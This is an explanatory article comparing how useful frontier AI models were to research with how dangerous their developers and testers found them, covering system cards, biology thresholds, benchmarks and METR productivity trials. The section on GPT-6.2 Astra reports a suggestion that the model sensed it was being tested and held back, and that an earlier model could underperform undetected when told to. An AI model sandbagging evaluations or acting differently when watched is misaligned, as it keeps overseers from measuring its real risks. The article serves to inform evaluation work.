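# How useful frontier AI models have been to research, and how dangerous they were found to be, 2024–2026

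## The two kinds of evidence and how they are compared

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best known are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and computer code, and since about 2025 they have also carried out long tasks with software tools. Scientists, mathematicians and programmers use them for research. The companies that build them also test whether they could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could speed up AI development until people lose control of it. There are therefore two public records, one of research help and one of danger. Inferring one from the other often leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a model that can do a biologist's work may not be able to help a terrorist.

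A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026, described the model as "substantially stronger" than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The largest gains were in coding, operating a computer and long office-type tasks. Anthropic claimed only "improvements" in mathematics and science, and judged that the model was "not close" to substituting for the company's own research scientists and engineers. It also judged that Opus 5 fell below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but as a precaution treated the model as able to give significant help with known ones.

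Part of that verdict was soon out of date. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its AI research threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold can be met in two ways, and Anthropic still did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to meeting it the other way, by replacing its staff.

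### Evidence of usefulness

Research usefulness is how much a model changes the quantity, quality or speed of researchers' work. Most of the evidence for it comes from test scores, controlled trials, workplace measurements and finished research results.

Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect. A developer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and counts the successes. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model, so scores are good for comparing generations. But research problems often lack the clear statement and checkable answer that a test item has. Some questions also leak into training data. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish them or rule out a capability. A higher score is decent evidence that a model got better at that sort of question, but it does not show whether anyone's research went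 faster.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people use a model, or which tasks it is used for, and compare the results with and without it. The difference is called uplift. Trials deserve the most weight as evidence of uplift because, of the four designs, only they directly address what would have happened without the model. But their results also go out of date fastest, because recruiting participants, running the trial and writing it up can take many months, by which time the model may be a generation or two old. Trials also tend to be small, and a null result is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model doesn't help, that the participants hadn't learned to use it, or that there were too few of them to detect the effect.

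Companies that build models also measure their use in their own workplaces. They count the share of code that a model wrote, survey staff, or log which tasks people hand over. These figures cover current models and real work at a scale no trial can match. But they have no comparison group, and the company counting usually sells the product. Activity is also easier to count than discovery, and the unit of measurement can be ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its safety policy because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean more productive researchers, when the company meant faster gains in AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

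The other kind of evidence is a finished result, such as a proof, a molecule or a paper that other specialists can check. One sound result is enough to show that such a result is possible with a model. It does not show how much a human steered the model, whether the field would have got there a month later without it, or how many other attempts failed, since few people publish failures.

### How developers reach a finding of danger

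A dangerous-capability finding is a developer's or outside tester's published conclusion about whether a model has a capability that could contribute to catastrophic harm. Each large developer has a written policy for reaching these findings, and the policies set out similar steps.

Assessments of danger begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what stops them today. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also covers only harm that people could not cause in the same way with existing tools. OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

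The danger tests try to measure the most a model can do, whereas much of the evidence on usefulness concerns what people get out of a model in ordinary use. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still regards the result as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to get work out of a model. Anthropic likewise tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reports the best score from several training snapshots. Automated tests come first, with pass marks set beforehand. If they raise doubts, the company can add slower work such as expert probing, laboratory studies or outside evaluation.

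The decision is not based on any single score. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision.

Opus 5 shows how much that judgement can matter. It roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, on automated biology tests, and sometimes beat it. One test came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that had given the same task to 57 human specialists. The model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 matched the top performers in the American labour market.

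Yet Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 on weapons risk, largely because of a small experiment in ordinary protein research. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts. In the first, it dropped the goal of avoiding the similar protein partway through and produced 17 unranked designs. In the second, it got stuck checking its own work and produced nothing.

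Three runs are weak evidence, and the Opus 5 tested was an early snapshot. Still, a day-long campaign is closer to research than a two-hour test. It is striking how much the danger finding relied on a usefulness result. Anthropic also skipped expert probing and human trials for Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not advance the frontier. Its verdict on novel weapons therefore depends heavily on the comparison with Mythos 5, and an error about Mythos 5 would also affect the verdict on Opus 5.

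The last step is deciding on safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a model at its High level, and during development as well for one at its Critical level. In biology, its guideline at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's main set of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), includes classifiers that screen conversations in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the model. A developer may also apply safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and known weapons. Once safeguards are in place, Anthropic considers a model's exact level of capability less important and may discuss it in less detail. That is reasonable as safety practice, but it leaves outsiders with a vaguer record of what the model can do.

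### The biological and chemical thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds in this field, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one mainly for new ones, but the details differ enough between the companies to matter.

Under OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", before the current generation of chatbots. A model reaches Critical if it "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as an agent comparable to those in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete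 "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies if a model has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold, CB-2, applies if a model "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. Anthropic explains that, with such a model, a well-resourced team could manage "end-to-end agent design and deployment" without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

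Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The same evidence could lead to different verdicts at different companies. High covers creating a weapon, while CB-1 also covers deploying it. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and made a known, regulated pathogen would meet OpenAI's Critical definition but might well fall short of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Only OpenAI's wording fixes a baseline year. This makes High easier to reach over time, because a model's help counts even if people could by now find it elsewhere, including from other models.

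### How the definitions changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The rewrite of April 15, 2025 kept only the upper two because, OpenAI said, the lower levels had played no practical part in the work. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that the lower levels triggered little but wanted them kept as a scale for comparing models. The complaint is fair for anyone tracking danger across model generations, because a model below High now has no published grade.

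OpenAI also gave the two remaining levels a common meaning across fields. High now means a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further study, leaving biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three tracked fields. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, subject to conditions that include saying so publicly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

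Anthropic made deeper changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. It emphasized published safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports covering all the company's models, and it separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. By July 8, Anthropic had published five versions in under five months, up to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

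The thresholds changed along with the policy. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI governance documents, the October 2024 text also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which CB-1 and CB-2 leave out. The upper weapons threshold has been defined in at least three ways. In March 2025 Anthropic defined it as substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By early 2026 it concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. On May 26, 2026, version 3.3 introduced the present test, which is whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a log of company documents, records that Anthropic regards this last change as a clarification. As worded, though, the new test looks harder to meet, because a model might help a competent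 team a good deal without being able to replace its rarest expert. Opus 5 came under the new wording two months later.

### The gap

The gap is the distance between the research help a model has been shown to give and the point at which its developer or an outside tester finds it dangerous. It is wide when researchers get a lot of help from models that remain below the danger thresholds, and narrow when a model is found dangerous at the same time as it is found useful, or earlier.

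Help and harm relate differently in each field, so a single figure for all of them would be meaningless. In AI research they are nearly the same quantity, because the danger thresholds concern how much models speed up that research. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, so the developer has to decide by context which work to allow. For example, Opus 5's safeguards let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. In biology, turning a good design into a weapon takes a lot of physical work, and a model can be excellent at the design but of little use for the rest. These policies set no danger threshold for pure mathematics.

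Usefulness and danger are also held to different standards of proof. Someone has to demonstrate usefulness, but a company may act on a danger just because it can't rule it out. The gap between the two can therefore appear to close because a developer became more cautious, or to open because it changed a definition, even though no model changed.

### The model generations

Comparisons over time need some fixed points. These are the main ones:

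- **2024:** Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June); OpenAI's GPT-4o (May) and o1 (preview in September, full release in December). OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering.
- **Early 2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), OpenAI's o3 (April) and Claude Opus 4 (May).
- **Late 2025:** GPT-5 (August), followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (both November).
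- **Spring 2026:** Claude Opus 4.6 (February), then Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI issued numbered updates to GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) and Opus 5 (July) came over the summer.
- **Autumn 2026:** GPT-6 Astra, whose safety assessment is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September), and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November).

Anthropic's model names indicate both tier and generation. Mythos is the strongest tier, and Fable 5 was the most capable model available to general users when Opus 5 was released. Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 but was weaker in biology and in exploiting software flaws because it belongs to a lower tier.

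## Why high scores on expert questions say little about research help or weapons risk

Much of the early evidence on both usefulness and danger came from exams. A developer could cite its model's score on one set of expert questions to show that the model was good at science, and its score on another to argue that the model couldn't help much with a weapon. The best models now beat specialists on many of these sets, but those results support much weaker conclusions about research and weapons than they seem to.

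### How four of the tests work

In November 2023 a group led by David Rein at New York University released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question with full access to the web and got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%. Experts in the right field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored about 39% on this subset. In September 2024 OpenAI reported about 78% for o1 and about 70% for experts with PhDs whom it had recruited. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

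Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, when older exams were becoming less useful for telling models apart. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI invited specialists around the world to submit questions and threw out those that leading models could already answer, which is partly why scores were low at launch. The final version has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, most with a short, exact answer. At launch, o1 scored under 10%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools. There is no human score for the whole exam because nobody is a specialist in everything it covers.

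The same two organisations and academic partners had released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in March 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make the test safe to publish, they asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material and left out the dangerous material itself. GPT-4 could already answer roughly four-fifths of the biology questions when the test was released, so the test had little room to show improvement in later models.

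The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and more practical, with questions about virology research and laboratory work, some of which include images. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies biological risk, gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. Model scores have climbed since late 2023. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, reached about 61%. SecureBio also wrote a second version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Both models scored almost exactly the same on it as on the original, which is mild evidence that shortcuts did not inflate the original scores.

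The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs tests of this kind, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry and kept them private. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the biology experts in early 2024, and the best model later scored 60% higher than they did, getting about 61% of the answers right. On troubleshooting questions about failed experiments, models passed the experts' score of 44% in mid-2024 and later scored almost 90% higher than it. On questions with photographs, such as bacterial colonies in a dish, they didn't pass the experts until mid-2025.

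### What the questions leave out

Every exam question has a checkable answer, even in FrontierMath, whose problems can take mathematicians days to solve. Much of a researcher's work happens before there is such a question to answer. Researchers have to choose a problem that is worth solving and might be solvable, and notice when a surprising result comes from a mistake in the setup. A model could score very well on GPQA and still add little to a laboratory that lacks good problems.

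The comparison with experts is also odd, because a virologist who gets a fifth of the VCT right can still run a virology laboratory. She can ask colleagues, take time to look things up, and run experiments. Either the test covers topics she rarely needs, or she makes up for what she doesn't know in ways the test excludes. In both cases, her score is a poor guide to her ability to do the work. There is no reason to think the same score would be a better guide for a model, which can't do physical work and has no laboratory experience.

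The missing physical skill matters especially for weapons. AISI tested part of this by scoring written laboratory procedures on a ten-point scale, where anything under five lacked an essential component, and then trying some of the procedures in a real laboratory. Models started to produce feasible procedures in late 2024. But someone still has to be able to carry them out, and only a trial in which people do the laboratory work can show whether a model makes up for inexperience.

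Exams that test steps separately don't show whether a model can combine them. AISI asked models to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to move genes around. The models had become good at finding the necessary sequences in online databases, even from vague instructions, but they still struggled to produce a whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

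Some answer keys contain wrong answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research contradicted the official answer in about 29% of them. To get a perfect score, a model would have to give those contradicted answers.

Test material also leaks in ways other than through training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find the one protein that binds to a target among five similar candidates. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one was right, but a label in the test software contained the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model worked out what it meant. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on this test, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. If the test counts a single correct pick, choosing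 one candidate at random should score about 20%. So the zero probably reflects how the model responded to the question more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI retired the test.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, all of which have to come out right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will complete the job only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), despite its high score on the individual steps.

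This figure depends heavily on how many of its errors the model notices and fixes. If it fixes half of them, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole job about 60% of the time. If it fixes four-fifths, those rates rise to 99% and 82%. Errors are easier to find and fix in some kinds of work than in others. When a program crashes, it prints the line where it went wrong, but a biology experiment may give no sign of trouble for two weeks, and then only a result that could have several causes.

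Independence is also a strong assumption. Errors may cluster because the model either understands the job or doesn't, and the job then succeeds more often because the failures fall in fewer attempts. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time could finish the whole job anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. It would finish 95% of the time if all 20 steps failed together in the same 5% of attempts, and never if every attempt contained exactly one error.

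Clustered errors are harder to fix, however, because a misunderstanding that spoils a step will often spoil the check on that step. Retrying also helps less. Three independent attempts at the job with a 36% chance of success would have about a 74% chance of at least one success, but a model that misunderstands the job may fail the same way each time.

### What low scores were good for

Exams are cheap enough to run on every snapshot of a model, and low scores used to be useful evidence about weapons risk. If nobody can build a certain weapon without certain knowledge, a model that lacks that knowledge can't be the one supplying it. A high score doesn't show that a model can help someone build the weapon, because knowledge alone is not enough. Exams were therefore useful for ruling out this danger in models like those of 2022, which scored well below AISI's biology experts.

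*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that no test can show that a model lacks a capability, even if the model fails it. OpenAI itself treats its test results as a lower bound on what its models can do. The paper's best example comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a standard test, but 71% on the first attempt after other researchers gave it better supporting software.

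That point is strong for long tasks with tools, where the supporting software does a lot, but weaker for plain questions of fact, where the software has less to add. Low scores on knowledge tests were decent evidence, though never proof, that a model posed little danger, provided that the testers had tried hard and dealt with refusals.

Tests stopped providing this evidence once models saturated them. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is an example, though it is a good test by the standards above. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps in any that came from a publication. For each of the 52 procedures, they wrote three questions describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. None of this material was online, and it drew on practical experience that other exams don't test. Twelve other PhDs took the test,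 and OpenAI set its threshold for concern at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% when OpenAI left out the questions the model refused, which implies that it refused about a quarter of the questions. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering dropping it. A model that scores above the threshold could be slightly or far better than a good postdoc at this kind of question, and the developer can say only that it can't rule out danger. To say more, the developer has to do slow, expensive work that few outsiders can repeat. Retiring a test also ends its series of scores, which makes it harder to compare one generation of models with the next.

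### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

To assess whether a model reaches its Critical level in biology, OpenAI now tests how well the model predicts the results of real experiments. GPT-6 Astra took four such tests. One, from Dyno Therapeutics, was already in use, and the other three are new and rely on unpublished data. None of the four is itself a weapons task.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Mark for concern | GPT-6 Astra |
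|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus shell will assemble | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single mutations change a human protein's activity | Variance explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well harmless stand-ins for bat viruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

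These tests avoid several problems with exams. The answers come from laboratory experiments rather than a question-writer, who could get them wrong, and unpublished results can't be in the training data. The tests also leave room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the first test it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set those for the three new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Missing a threshold chosen this way is weaker evidence of safety than scoring below people who do the work. Predicting a result is also only one step in a longer job.

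### Four assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra went through a wider range of biology tests in autumn 2026, and the testers came away with noticeably different impressions.

OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra. Scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones, according to the AI newsletter thezvi's review of the system card. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights two new exploratory tests that are closer to research than to an exam. For Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 private experimental results, and the model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, and is scored separately on accuracy and novelty. A model that did well on both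 tests would be useful to many biologists. OpenAI runs EUREKA-Bench because it thinks the same creativity could open dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

SecureBio had early access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. It found mixed changes and no clear improvement overall. The model gained about three points on the VCT and a little on a test about human pathogens. It scored lower than before on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge where GPT-6 Astra had already fallen to 61.6% from GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. Results on longer tasks were also mixed. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, a version without biological safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance. The same version scored 69.8% on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' order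 checks, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements, according to thezvi. Its test simulated several weeks of laboratory work in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. Without human guidance once a run had started, the model chose the experiments, operated the simulated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data.

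Finally, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

These findings can all be true because the testers measured different things. SecureBio's exams score each answer separately, whereas Sequitur's simulation measured a long chain of work with chances to recover. In the example above, raising success per step from 95% to 98% would add only three points on an exam, but it raises success on the 20-step job from 36% to 67%. Better recovery from mistakes would raise success on the whole job further without changing the exam score. Threat ideation is a separate skill, since a model can get better at carrying out a plan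 without getting better at thinking of one.

thezvi offers a darker explanation, that the model sensed it was under test and held back. There is some support for this. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model gave more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when told to. But the model would have had to hold back on some of SecureBio's tests while improving on the VCT, and then perform at full strength in Sequitur's simulation. That is possible, but the difference between the tests explains the same pattern with fewer assumptions.

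OpenAI's claims about usefulness are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the model the best in the world for scientists and cites a nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer. But on MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug-chemistry problems, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.5%, according to OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 58.2%, so most of the improvement came earlier. OpenAI took these problems from published papers and patents, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

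Sequitur's result is the hardest of the four to turn into a judgement about danger. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which most would-be attackers lack, and it can include only the difficulties its designers thought of. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. It kept the model at High for biology and chemistry and has begun working through four detailed scenarios to prepare for a model that reaches Critical.

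## Controlled tests of AI help in software and machine-learning engineering

Longer work is easiest to test in software, because a tester can run the finished program and score it automatically. Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that gives tasks to models and times people working with and without AI. In 2025, models were improving quickly on METR's tasks, but the developers in its main trial worked more slowly when they used AI.

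### Research engineering against the clock

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. The test software measures each result as a number, such as running time. METR rescaled these numbers so that the starting code scores 0 and METR's own good solution scores 1. It then had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. AI developers use similar engineering tests to judge whether a model has reached an AI research threshold.

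The AI systems tested were agents, meaning models connected to software that lets them run commands and edit files. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

Agents led early mostly because they were faster. An agent can write and test a first solution in minutes, while an expert new to the task may spend much of the first two hours reading the code. Agents could also make several short attempts and keep the best, which works well when scoring is instant. But they gained less from extra time than experts did because they were worse at building on earlier attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined 32 failed runs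 by o1 on a wider set of tasks and found that the model gave up too early in 16. An older version of GPT-4 more often repeated an action that had already failed.

### How a time horizon works

Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 163 other tasks, which take people from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. A single very slow attempt distorts this less than it would an ordinary average. Every result had to be a pass or a fail, so for RE-Bench the researchers set the pass mark at the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours.

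They then fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit estimates the model's 50% time horizon, h, and a parameter β that sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero, so p is 50%.

Suppose h, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is two hours, roughly METR's later figure for o3. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h. Taking it as five times shorter, or 24 minutes, makes β about 0.86 with natural logarithms, so the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^0.86. The model then has a 64% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, where the odds are (1/4)^0.86, or about 0.30.

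The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not help with many of the failures.

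### The series and where it breaks down

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated its figures:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon in minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

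In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

The reason for the warning is that METR was running out of tasks that models fail, and it needs enough of them to find where a model's success rate crosses 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the crossing point depends on a few failures and on estimated human times. The interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under three hours to over twelve. METR had said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026)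 that the suite was nearly saturated.

The speed of the trend is also less certain than the chart suggests. The best horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks alone made progress look faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for models rises with human time and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o started in that easier range, so the rapid growth since 2024 probably somewhat overstates how much models improved.

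METR replaced much of this test setup in its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's staff may be strict judges of evaluations, but designing a useful one is research work, and most of the older tasks involved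 nothing like it.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that models' horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies. Kwa and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same problem. Models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

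A model that can do a task may not help someone who already knows how to do it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from open-source projects they worked on, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. When allowed AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

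Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

It is a strange result, since nobody had to use AI on any task. A developer who could tell when it would help should have lost little or nothing from having the option. The developers were decent judges of how long tasks would take, but they misjudged what AI did to those times. Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes and found some evidence that five contributed:

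- overoptimism about AI
- the developers' familiarity with the code
- the size and complexity of the projects
- unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions)
- unwritten knowledge about the projects, which the AI lacked

Screen recordings showed that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

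METR's interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. If that is the usual 95% interval, the p-value is about 0.03, whereas *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for studies of this kind, recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The true slowdown could easily have been small. But the trial is much stronger evidence against a large speed-up, because the savings that developers and experts predicted are far outside the interval. The trial covered one kind of developer and project, and Becker and colleagues said that small new projects or unfamiliar code might see real gains.

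People's mistaken beliefs about the effect may matter longer than the 19% figure, which was bound to go out of date. If people can use a tool for weeks and still misjudge whether it speeds them up or slows them down, surveys of AI speed-ups deserve a lot of suspicion. METR (2026) still runs such surveys as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence. Anthropic's own staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence in autumn 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

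### Why the repeat was inconclusive

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the one from the original trial, so chance could explain part of the change from slower to faster.

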